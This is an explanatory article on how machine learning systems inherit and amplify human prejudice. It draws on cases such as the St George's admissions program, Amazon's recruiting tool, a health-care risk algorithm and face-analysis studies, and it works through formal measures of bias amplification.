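# How machine learning systems copy and amplify human prejudice, and whether trained data-ethics staff can prevent it

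## What it means for a system to learn from past human decisions

In machine learning, a program derives rules from recorded examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many of those examples record past human decisions, such as whom a college admitted or which borrowers a bank turned away. Any prejudice in those decisions becomes a pattern in the records, which the program can learn along with the others. The result is usually called bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups when the system's purpose cannot justify that difference.

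### St George's Hospital Medical School

An early and well-documented case of software copying human prejudice comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. In that sift, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone. Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies in how the staff judged candidates. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

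The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Both served as proxies, which are recorded features that carry information about a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law or common morality forbids unequal treatment. According to IEEE Spectrum, applicants lost 15 points for having a non-European name and three points on average for being a woman.

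Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, tells how the scoring came to light. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an open office in November 1986 while an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-Caucasian woman, the score was 37. The white man would get an interview and the woman would be rejected. High scores evidently counted against applicants, so IEEE Spectrum is wrong to describe points being deducted, but its figures of 15 and 3 points do add up to the 18-point difference that Collier saw.

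Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of discrimination. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *st georges medical school*, 1988).

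Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program may have led the school to refuse interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500 applicants, but the editorial also mentions about 12 applicants for each of 150 places, or 1,800 in total, which is closer to 2,000. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year. The figure of 60 is best read as a ceiling. It is 3% of the applicants, but equals about 12% of the interviews, because the school interviewed only about a quarter of those who applied. Roughly 70% of the people interviewed got an offer.

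The make-up of the student body did not reveal any of this. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places. Among the school's entrants, 37% of non-Caucasians had come in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. They got in on their grades despite the sift. A group's share of the final intake can therefore look healthy even when one step of the process works against that group.

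According to the Commission's report, quoted by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Franglen watched for several years how the selectors at St George's decided and altered the program to match. He put in the negative weightings for women and non-Caucasians himself. Later writers often describe the case as machine learning. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), for instance, describes the system as "trained on the admission files from earlier years". With machine learning, nobody would have had to notice the pattern in the selectors' decisions before the program could reproduce it.

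### How a program learns from examples

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain the automatic version with a spam filter. A developer starts with a million emails, 60% of which people have marked as spam. Each email is a training example, and the whole collection is the training data. The mark is the label, the answer that the program has to learn to predict. Features are the recorded properties the program can use to predict it, such as a message's length, words, spelling errors and sender. Training searches for the combination of features that best matches the labels. It produces a model, which in the simplest case is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. For a new email, the model outputs a prediction, such as a 99% chance that a human would label the message as spam. Error is the gap between predictions and labels, and training adjusts the weights to make it small.

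A spam filter trained on messages that people have labeled predicts what a person would do with a new message, because its labels contain only human verdicts. A bank's model trained on old loans is somewhat different, since its labels record whether each borrower repaid. A school's model trained on old admissions decisions is like the spam filter, because its labels are also human judgments.

A small invented example shows what follows. Take 200 applicants with identical grades, 100 with European names and 100 with non-European names, and suppose that the selectors accepted 60 of the applicants with European names and 40 of the others. Write the label as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and label. If a share $p$ of a group has the label 1, and the model predicts $q$ for every member of the group, the error for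 that group is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. An even-handed model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.6 for European names and 0.4 for non-European names has an error of 0.24, so training will settle on the unequal predictions. Nobody instructed the program to discriminate. By the only yardstick it has, the discriminating model is the more accurate one, because error here means distance from the selectors' decisions, whatever the applicants deserved. Franglen's 90–95% was a yardstick of the same kind. It could show that the program resembled the panel, and it could not show that the panel was fair.

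### Reproducing, enlarging or reducing the difference

Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 are not yet decisions. What becomes of the selectors' 20-point gap depends on which features the model receives and on how the school turns predictions into offers:

- The model reproduces the gap if the school admits each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction: about 60 and 40 get in.
- It enlarges the gap if the school admits everyone whose prediction is above 0.5: all 100 applicants with European names get in, and none of the others.
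- It reduces the gap if the developers withhold names and the remaining features carry only traces of them: perhaps 53 and 47 get in.

Bias amplification occurs when a difference between groups is larger in a model's outputs than in its training data. Researchers have several formal measures of it.

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the St George's program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They may well have been right, but the program's rate of agreement with the panel does not establish it. If the two agreed on 90–95% of applicants, as IEEE Spectrum reads the figure, they disagreed on 100 to 200 out of 2,000, more than the 60 whom the program may have wrongly excluded. The program was harsher than the panel if those disagreements mostly went against women and minority applicants, and milder if they mostly went the other way. Only a breakdown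 by group could show which was true. When Collier confronted him, Franglen said, "It used to be worse", which suggests that the penalties had not always been the same size.

Withholding the protected attribute shrinks the gap in the invented example, but it can also widen a gap. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports simulated college admissions based on predicted college grades, using a nationally representative sample of teenagers. The researchers compared models at the same standard, with 14% of admitted students going on to a grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of those admitted under a model that was blind to race. They made up 11% when the researchers first adjusted the data so that black and white students had the same average on every high-school predictor, and 19% when the model could use race.

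The race-blind model did worst for black students because test scores and other predictors relate to college success differently in the two groups. It placed some students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the race-aware model put, accurately, in the safest tenth. Knowing students' race can help a model correct a misleading test score when the label records how they later performed, but it lets the model copy the penalty when the label records the decisions of prejudiced selectors. Including race can therefore narrow or widen a gap, and the only way to find out which is to measure it.

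*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* notes that an assessment of an algorithm depends on whether it is compared with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with the decisions of an ideal world. The St George's program did obvious harm compared with an ideal panel, but it may have changed rather little compared with the actual one. Human selectors elsewhere were hardly a safe alternative. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to win a place, after adjusting for qualifications. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because its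 bias could be read in the program's code. Such bias is harder to find in a large modern model, which may have billions of weights, none of them labelled "female".

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

The harm at St George's was one of allocation, in which a system helps to decide who gets something of value and gives some groups less of it than they are due. There it was interviews, but it can also be jobs, loans or medical care. Harms of representation concern how a system portrays a group, and they can occur when nobody is applying for anything. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount a 2013 finding that Google searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements beside the results suggesting that the person had an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. They write that the system had presumably learned which advertisements people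 clicked on most.

Such an advertisement linked a kind of name with crime but did not itself deny anyone a job. If an employer saw it while looking up a candidate, the candidate could then lose an interview, so one kind of harm can lead to the other. The two harms require different evidence. An investigator can count refused applicants and sometimes find them again. St George's, for example, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three whom it had previously rejected. A skewed portrayal shows up only as a frequency across many outputs, and often has no identifiable victim to compensate.

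### The two claims

Much of the argument over these systems is about two claims. One is that systems trained on records of human behaviour carry forward the prejudice in those records, and sometimes enlarge it. The St George's case makes it easy to believe that systems carry prejudice forward, but a person, rather than the system, did the learning there, and the case offers no good evidence that systems enlarge prejudice. Support for the claim has to come from systems that learned their own weights.

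The other claim is that organisations building such systems should employ data-ethics staff, whose job is to find and reduce ethical problems in data and models, and that this would make the systems less biased. The Commission recommended something similar in 1988. It wanted everyone involved in selection to be trained in the risk of discrimination, and it held staff responsible for finding out what a selection program contained.

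Whether training was what St George's lacked depends on which account is right. According to Younge, the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that the subject never came up when it reviewed the program. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and that Franglen assured them the effect would be marginal. Collier adds that Evans, the junior administrator, raised the discrimination internally in 1984 and that his line manager told him to keep it confidential. If the school's account is right, someone who knew what to look for might have stopped the program years earlier. But Evans did know about the discrimination, and the program ran for another two years. The claim that trained staff can prevent bias therefore assumes both that they would find bias others miss and that their employers would act on it.

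## How prejudice enters the training data

Franglen wrote penalties into his program himself, whereas the developers of the systems described here supplied records and let training find the weights. The models still treated groups differently. This can happen because past decisions are used as labels, because a convenient target stands in for the real one, or because some groups are missing from the data. Developers often respond by deleting the protected attribute, which reduces the difference in treatment less than they expect.

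### Past decisions used as labels

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on accounts from five people familiar with the work. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained the models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

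By 2015 the company had realised that the models were not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

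A shortage of women in the records alone does not explain this. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires one in ten of each. Men make up 80% of the people hired, but a model that predicts hiring would score both sexes 0.1 and would not penalize the word "women's". The penalty appears if managers hired women at a lower rate than men with similar résumés. It also appears if the developers train the model to look for people who resemble past employees, because a word that is rare among employees then counts against an applicant. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, leans towards the resemblance explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that such a search is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin does not report what Amazon trained its model to predict, so it is unclear whether its managers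 had preferred men to equally good women.

On either explanation, the human choice that caused the harm was to let the company's past intake define a good candidate. The company could easily have exposed the problem by removing the word "women's" from a résumé and checking whether the number of stars changed. Comparing the average scores of men and women with similar experience would also catch penalties that nobody had thought to look for. This is useful because 500 models with 50,000 terms each make 25 million combinations, too many to read through.

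Amazon's team found the problem and edited the models to be neutral to those terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that training can produce a penalty nobody wrote, but it is little help in estimating how many women lost a job because of it.

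### A convenient target that stands in for the real one

Medical spending is easier to trust as a label than a hiring decision, because it looks more like a fact than someone's judgment. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

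The algorithm takes in a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label it is trained to predict is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

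The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 to see whether people with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

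Yet the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. Black patients, though, generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that can keep people from care, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the consulting room. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

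To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, an ideal result that no working algorithm achieved.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race and changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

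| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share. It also made forecasts of total cost less accurate, which matters only to the extent that the programme exists to save money.

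The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the improved version was still planned for a future round of development.

People chose to predict cost, and the choice was defensible. Insurers record cost for everybody, the programme was partly meant to reduce it, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Nobody noticed the problem because, as at St George's, comparing predictions with the label cannot show that the label is wrong. Comparing a second measure of need across racial groups, among patients with equal scores, revealed it. The same check applies wherever a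 convenient record is used in place of what people want to measure, such as supervisors' ratings for good work or arrests for crime.

### Groups missing from the data

A model can also make mistakes about people who rarely appear in its training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined IJB-A and Adience, two public collections of faces that researchers used to test such software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, although the US government had developed it to be geographically diverse.

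The two researchers therefore assembled their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the faces to the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale that runs from the palest skin to the darkest. The study counts types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker. These are the shares of faces that each product misclassified:

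| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Bad photographs might have caused the gap, since some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were the most consistent. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, and misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. (That subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the zero is a rough estimate.)

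None of the companies disclosed its training data, so missing faces are a likely but unconfirmed cause here. Skin colour alone does not explain the Face++ results, because that product did as well on darker men as on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of dressing and presenting as a man or a woman.

Developers chose to build and test the product with whatever faces were easiest to collect, and to judge it by a single average accuracy figure. On a test set with IJB-A's proportions, a product that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and nobody else would be right 98.5% of the time. The remedy is to report the error rate for each combination of skin type and sex, using a test set with enough people in each group.

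People often cite *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task from the one it tested. Face recognition compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected to this confusion and measured recognition itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They call a match between two different people a false positive, and a failure to match two photographs of one person a false negative.

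Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates in face recognition often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than three. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were generally most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. On American police mugshots, Black and white people had the lowest false negative rates. Saying that face recognition is "worse" for a group therefore means little without specifying the kind of error and the kind of photograph. Some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable group difference in false positives.

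Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of the pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This is the study's best evidence that training data matter, because it rules out the idea that East Asian faces are inherently hard to tell apart. On *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks its continuing tests, NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of false positives and links false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. Missing data may not explain everything, though, because women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets, with no such reversal. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), which describes work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, calls the problem multi-faceted.

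Large ratios can sit on top of small numbers. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from a trade body with an interest in the answer, gives an example in which the false positive rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. Those rates are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which must therefore have been 0.01%. But a police search makes many comparisons. If each one has a false positive rate $f$ and is independent of the rest, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ photographs is

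$$1-(1-f)^N$$

In a search of 1,000 photographs of people from the same group as the person searched for, the chance of at least one false match is 9.5% at the white men's rate and 63% at the Black women's rate. These figures are not estimates for any real police force, because operators can set a stricter threshold and some search algorithms do not work by simple pairwise comparison. But they show why even a rate of a tenth of a percent is a concern when a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

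Singal (2026) reported in September that different companies now led NIST's rankings but that the gaps between groups remained (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). Results from police use are less clear. Liang (2026) reported that London's rail police had scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match (*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*), but a single error cannot reveal a difference between groups. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition, cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women in research behind a Metropolitan Police pilot of face matching on officers' phones. That figure is hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of photographs searched.

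### Proxies that survive when the protected attribute is deleted

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, use the term "fairness through unawareness" for approaches such as deleting sex from a model's inputs. Deleting it is not enough to ensure that the model treats women as well as men, as an invented example shows.

Suppose past managers hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. The records also show that 40 of the women and none of the men belonged to a women's chess club, which has nothing to do with merit. The managers ignored membership, and among the women they hired 30% of members and 30% of non-members.

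| Group | People | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Women without the feature | 60 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Women with the feature | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |

A developer now deletes sex and trains a model to predict who was hired. The model can only separate people with the feature from everyone else, and the predictions with the smallest error are the shares hired in those two groups:

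$$\frac{12}{40}=0.30 \qquad\qquad \frac{50+18}{100+60}=0.425$$

Every man scores 0.425. The women's average is $0.4\times0.30+0.6\times0.425=0.375$. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, but it has not closed.

The remaining gap comes entirely from the lower scores of the 40 women in the chess club. The managers had treated them like other women, but the model scores them lower. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 0.40, it will see all 100 men, the other 60 women and nobody from the chess club. More such features would widen the gap. If another item in the records picked out the remaining 60 women, the scores would return to 0.50 for men and 0.30 for women, as if the developer had deleted nothing.

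A résumé screener with 50,000 terms has many such items, so Amazon's edits to a few words gave little assurance. With photographs, there may be no column for sex or race to delete. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that an image carries this information implicitly, in the pixels that the model needs for its task.

Deleting the proxy as well would work in the example, where everyone would then score 0.40, because the feature is useless and all the applicants are equally good. Real features are seldom so easy to discard. Kusner and Loftus mention a parole algorithm that uses the number of previous offences, which reflects both a person's conduct and past bias in policing. Researchers who rely on unawareness must then either throw away most of their data or keep data they know is biased.

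The mistake in the hiring example was to assume that deleting sex from the data would solve the problem even though the managers' labels were left unchanged. A developer could have tested this assumption by trying to predict sex from the remaining features. Guessing "woman" for everyone with the feature and "man" for everyone else is right for 140 of the 200 people, compared with 100 by chance. Comparing the average scores of men and women is a more direct check, but it requires a record of each applicant's sex kept outside the model. A company that deletes sex from all its files cannot calculate those averages, which were 0.375 and 0.425 in the example, and will probably believe that it has solved the problem.

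### The objection that data are not the only source

Dehdashtian and colleagues write that loss functions, as well as datasets, can create or magnify bias. A loss function is the formula for error that training makes as small as possible. Designers choose it, so blaming only the data can understate their responsibility.

Suppose that a symptom signals a disease in 20% of patients from a large group and 60% of patients from a small one. The training data contain 100 patients with the symptom, 90 from the large group and 10 from the small group, the same proportions as in the population. Every label is correct. A model that cannot distinguish the groups and minimises average squared error will predict 0.24 for everyone with the symptom, because 18 + 6 of the 100 are ill. That is 4 points too high for the large group and 36 points too low for the small one. If the designer gave the two groups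 equal weight in the loss function, the model would predict 0.40, which is wrong by 20 points for each group. A model that could distinguish the groups could predict the correct rate for both. More data in the same proportions would not change these results.

Setting a threshold is also a design decision. Buolamwini and Gebru note that the three companies fixed the cut-off between "male" and "female" themselves and did not let customers change it, although the choice affects how errors are distributed across groups. Grother and colleagues found that most face-recognition systems apply one threshold to everybody, so a group whose faces tend to get higher similarity scores will have more false matches.

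The objection is correct, and the health algorithm supports it. The researchers trained three models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. Obermeyer and colleagues count the label as part of the data, and they recommend changing it before trying new statistical techniques. Whether a bad target is a "data" or "design" problem is partly a matter of terminology, but misdiagnosing the problem leads to the wrong repair. Claims from another million patients would have made the hospital's spending forecast more precise, but Black patients would still have had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

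## How training enlarges a difference already in the data

A model's answers can be more lopsided than the labels it learned from, even when every label is correct. The simplest cause is that training rewards accuracy. When a model has little evidence about a case, it will be right most often if it predicts the most common label in the training data. Many such predictions make that label more common in the model's answers than it was in the data.

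### Guessing the majority

Suppose that 100 photographs show people cooking, 66 of them women and 34 men. The person is clearly visible in 60 of the photographs and unclear in the other 40, with the same proportion of women in each set. A model that labels the clear photographs correctly finds about 40 women there. It then labels all 40 unclear photographs "woman", because that is the more likely label, and so reports about 80 women in all. Labelling a random 66% of the unclear photographs "woman" and the rest "man" would have kept the proportion right, but only about 55% of those labels would have been correct ($0.66^2+0.34^2$), compared with 66% when the model labels them all "woman".

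If the majority makes up a share $p$ of all cases, and a share $u$ of cases is unclear, a model that guesses the majority in every unclear case assigns a share $p+u(1-p)$ to the majority. The excess over $p$ is zero when the evidence is always clear. When the two groups are the same size, favouring one in unclear cases does not improve accuracy.

Evidence is usually a matter of degree. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated the excess for a model that makes the best possible use of its features, assuming that the features follow a bell curve within each of two classes:

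$$1-p-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the larger class, $D$ is the distance between the averages of the two classes in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose the larger class makes up 75% of cases. The model assigns 79% of cases to that class when the averages are two standard deviations apart, and 99% when they are half a standard deviation apart. Leino and colleagues call this excess unavoidable, but they mean only that removing it makes the model somewhat less accurate, which a developer can still choose to accept.

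Cutoffs have a similar effect. In the earlier hiring example, a cutoff of 0.40 let through all the men but only 60% of the women, which doubled the managers' gap from 20 points to 40. Every score was either 0.30 or 0.425, so a cutoff of 0.25 would let everyone through and a cutoff of 0.45 would let nobody through, leaving no gap in either case. It therefore makes little sense to say a model amplifies bias without saying how its scores are turned into decisions.

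### Measuring amplification in photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) defined a formal measure of amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* and applied it to two image tasks. In the first, a model identifies the activity in a photograph and its roles, such as who is performing it and with what tool. For this task, the researchers selected 212 human activities and about 60,000 photographs from the imSitu collection. In the second, a model identifies the objects in a photograph and classifies the person in it as a man or a woman. For this task, they used 66 kinds of object from the MS-COCO collection and took each person's gender from human-written captions.

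Their bias score for an output $o$, such as cooking, and a group $g$, such as women, is that group's share of the images with that output:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

where $c$ counts images. They calculate the score once from the training labels, written $b^*$, and once from the model's predictions on new images, written $\tilde b$. Mean amplification is then

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\;b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

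where $|O|$ is the number of outputs and $|G|$ the number of groups. With two groups, this means taking the group that was in the majority for each activity or object during training, and averaging how far its share grew.

For cooking, the women's share grew from 66% to 84%. A model that followed the rule above would produce this result if it guessed on about 53 of every 100 photographs. That much guessing is plausible, because the imSitu model got both the activity and the role right only about 24% of the time.

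The paper's abstract reports this result confusingly, stating that cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training data and that the model raises this disparity to 68%. Both figures are percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares. Women made up about 67% of the people in the cooking images in the training data and men 33%, a gap of about 34 points. In the predictions, the shares were 84% and 16%, a gap of 68 points. Women outnumbered men by two to one in the data and by about five to one in the predictions.

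Cooking was an extreme case. On images set aside for development, the average amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 points for objects. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, compared with 66% of objects. Amplification was stronger where the data were already lopsided. When one gender had at least 70% of the training images, it averaged 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 points for objects. For the activity "serving", the women's share rose from 60% in the training data to 88% in the model's predictions. For "tuning", the men's share rose from 88% to 100%.

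Zhao and colleagues also devised a remedy, which leaves training alone and adjusts the answers afterwards. The model first labels a whole batch of images. For each activity, the program then checks whether the men's share is within 5 points of the share in the training data. If it is not, the program adds a penalty to the score of the over-predicted gender and has the model label the images again, for up to 100 rounds. After each round it updates the penalty $\lambda$ by the rule

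$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\eta v)$$

where $v$ is the amount by which the batch breaks the limit and $\eta$ is a step size, which they set to 0.1. Because the penalty is the same for every image of an activity, labels flip first where the model was closest to undecided.

On test images, this reduced Zhao and colleagues' measure from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, while accuracy fell by no more than 0.13 points. But the men's share of cooking rose only from 16% to 20%. The method needs many images at once, and it assumes that new images have the same mix of men and women as the training images. Even if it worked perfectly, the predictions would still be as imbalanced as the training data.

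### Which prediction is at fault

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the released COCO predictions and found that the 2017 measure can record an increase in bias as a reduction. Men appear in 71% of the COCO images of men or women, but in only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The measure treats ovens as associated with men because men appear in more than half of the oven images. The model under-predicted men in images with ovens, which strengthened the real association with women, and the measure recorded this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

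The measure can also give different values for changes of the same size. In one of their examples, 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another perform a task. If a model mistakenly labels all 50 in the first group as performing it, that group's rate rises by 20 percentage points and the measure gives 0.033. If the model instead labels nobody in the second group as performing it, that group's rate falls by 20 percentage points and the measure gives 0.2.

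The fault with the most practical importance is that the measure mixes two kinds of mistake. A model may see a woman and wrongly conclude that she is cooking, or see cooking and wrongly conclude that the cook is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. For a protected group $a$ and a task $t$, the two differences are

$$\Delta_{A\to T}=P(\hat T_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

$$\Delta_{T\to A}=P(\hat A_a=1\mid T_t=1)-P(A_a=1\mid T_t=1)$$

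where a hat marks a prediction. Each difference keeps its sign if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and changes sign otherwise. The final measure is the average over all pairs of groups and tasks. Because it compares joint occurrence with chance, a surplus of men in the collection no longer makes ovens look masculine.

The results for keyboards show why the separation matters. Men accounted for 70% of the keyboard images in the data, but 83% of the images in which the model detected a keyboard. The error was in how the model labelled people. Among images that really contained a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. It did not detect too many keyboards in images of men, finding them in only 0.20% of those images when the true figure was 0.32%. Trying to fix the object detector would therefore have targeted the wrong part of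 the problem.

In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in the photographs. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, but the separate measures show that amplification increased in only one direction. Amplification from gender to object fell from about zero to −0.005, because the person was no longer visible in the image. Amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had only the objects to predict gender from. A developer can remove this second kind by not having the model predict gender, which few applications require.

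Wang and Russakovsky found a much simpler repair that worked better than the 2017 constraints. The COCO model had labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when 71.2% did. They moved the cutoff for "man" until the two shares matched. This reduced the old measure from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 for the constraint method. Much of the amplification that the original study measured for objects therefore came from a badly placed cutoff, although the old measure's faults apply to the 0.001 as well.

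### Datasets that look balanced

Neither measure can detect amplification when every task has equal numbers of men and women, because there is no difference in those numbers to enlarge. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives an example of what the measures miss. Suppose half the people in the cooking images are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. Nobody has labelled the hairnets. The model may learn to answer "woman" whenever an image contains one, and both older measures will still be zero.

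An earlier measure, called leakage, dealt with balanced data by testing how well a second model could predict gender from the first model's answers, but it could not separate the two directions. The measure of Tokas and colleagues, directional predictability amplification (DPA), does both. For the direction from gender to task, they train a small model to predict the true task labels from gender, and another to predict the main model's task predictions from gender. If their success rates are $\Psi^D$ and $\Psi^M$, then

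$$\text{DPA}=\frac{\Psi^M-\Psi^D}{\Psi^M+\Psi^D}$$

Success rates of 0.6 on the labels and 0.9 on the predictions would give 0.2. The main model's ordinary mistakes would distort the comparison, so the researchers first add random errors to the true labels until the labels are only as accurate as the predictions.

The researchers tested DPA on 6,156 COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women for each of 12 objects. As they covered more of each person, DPA for the direction from object to gender rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the 2021 measure stayed at zero. For one prediction, maps of the influential pixels showed that the model relied increasingly on skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects.

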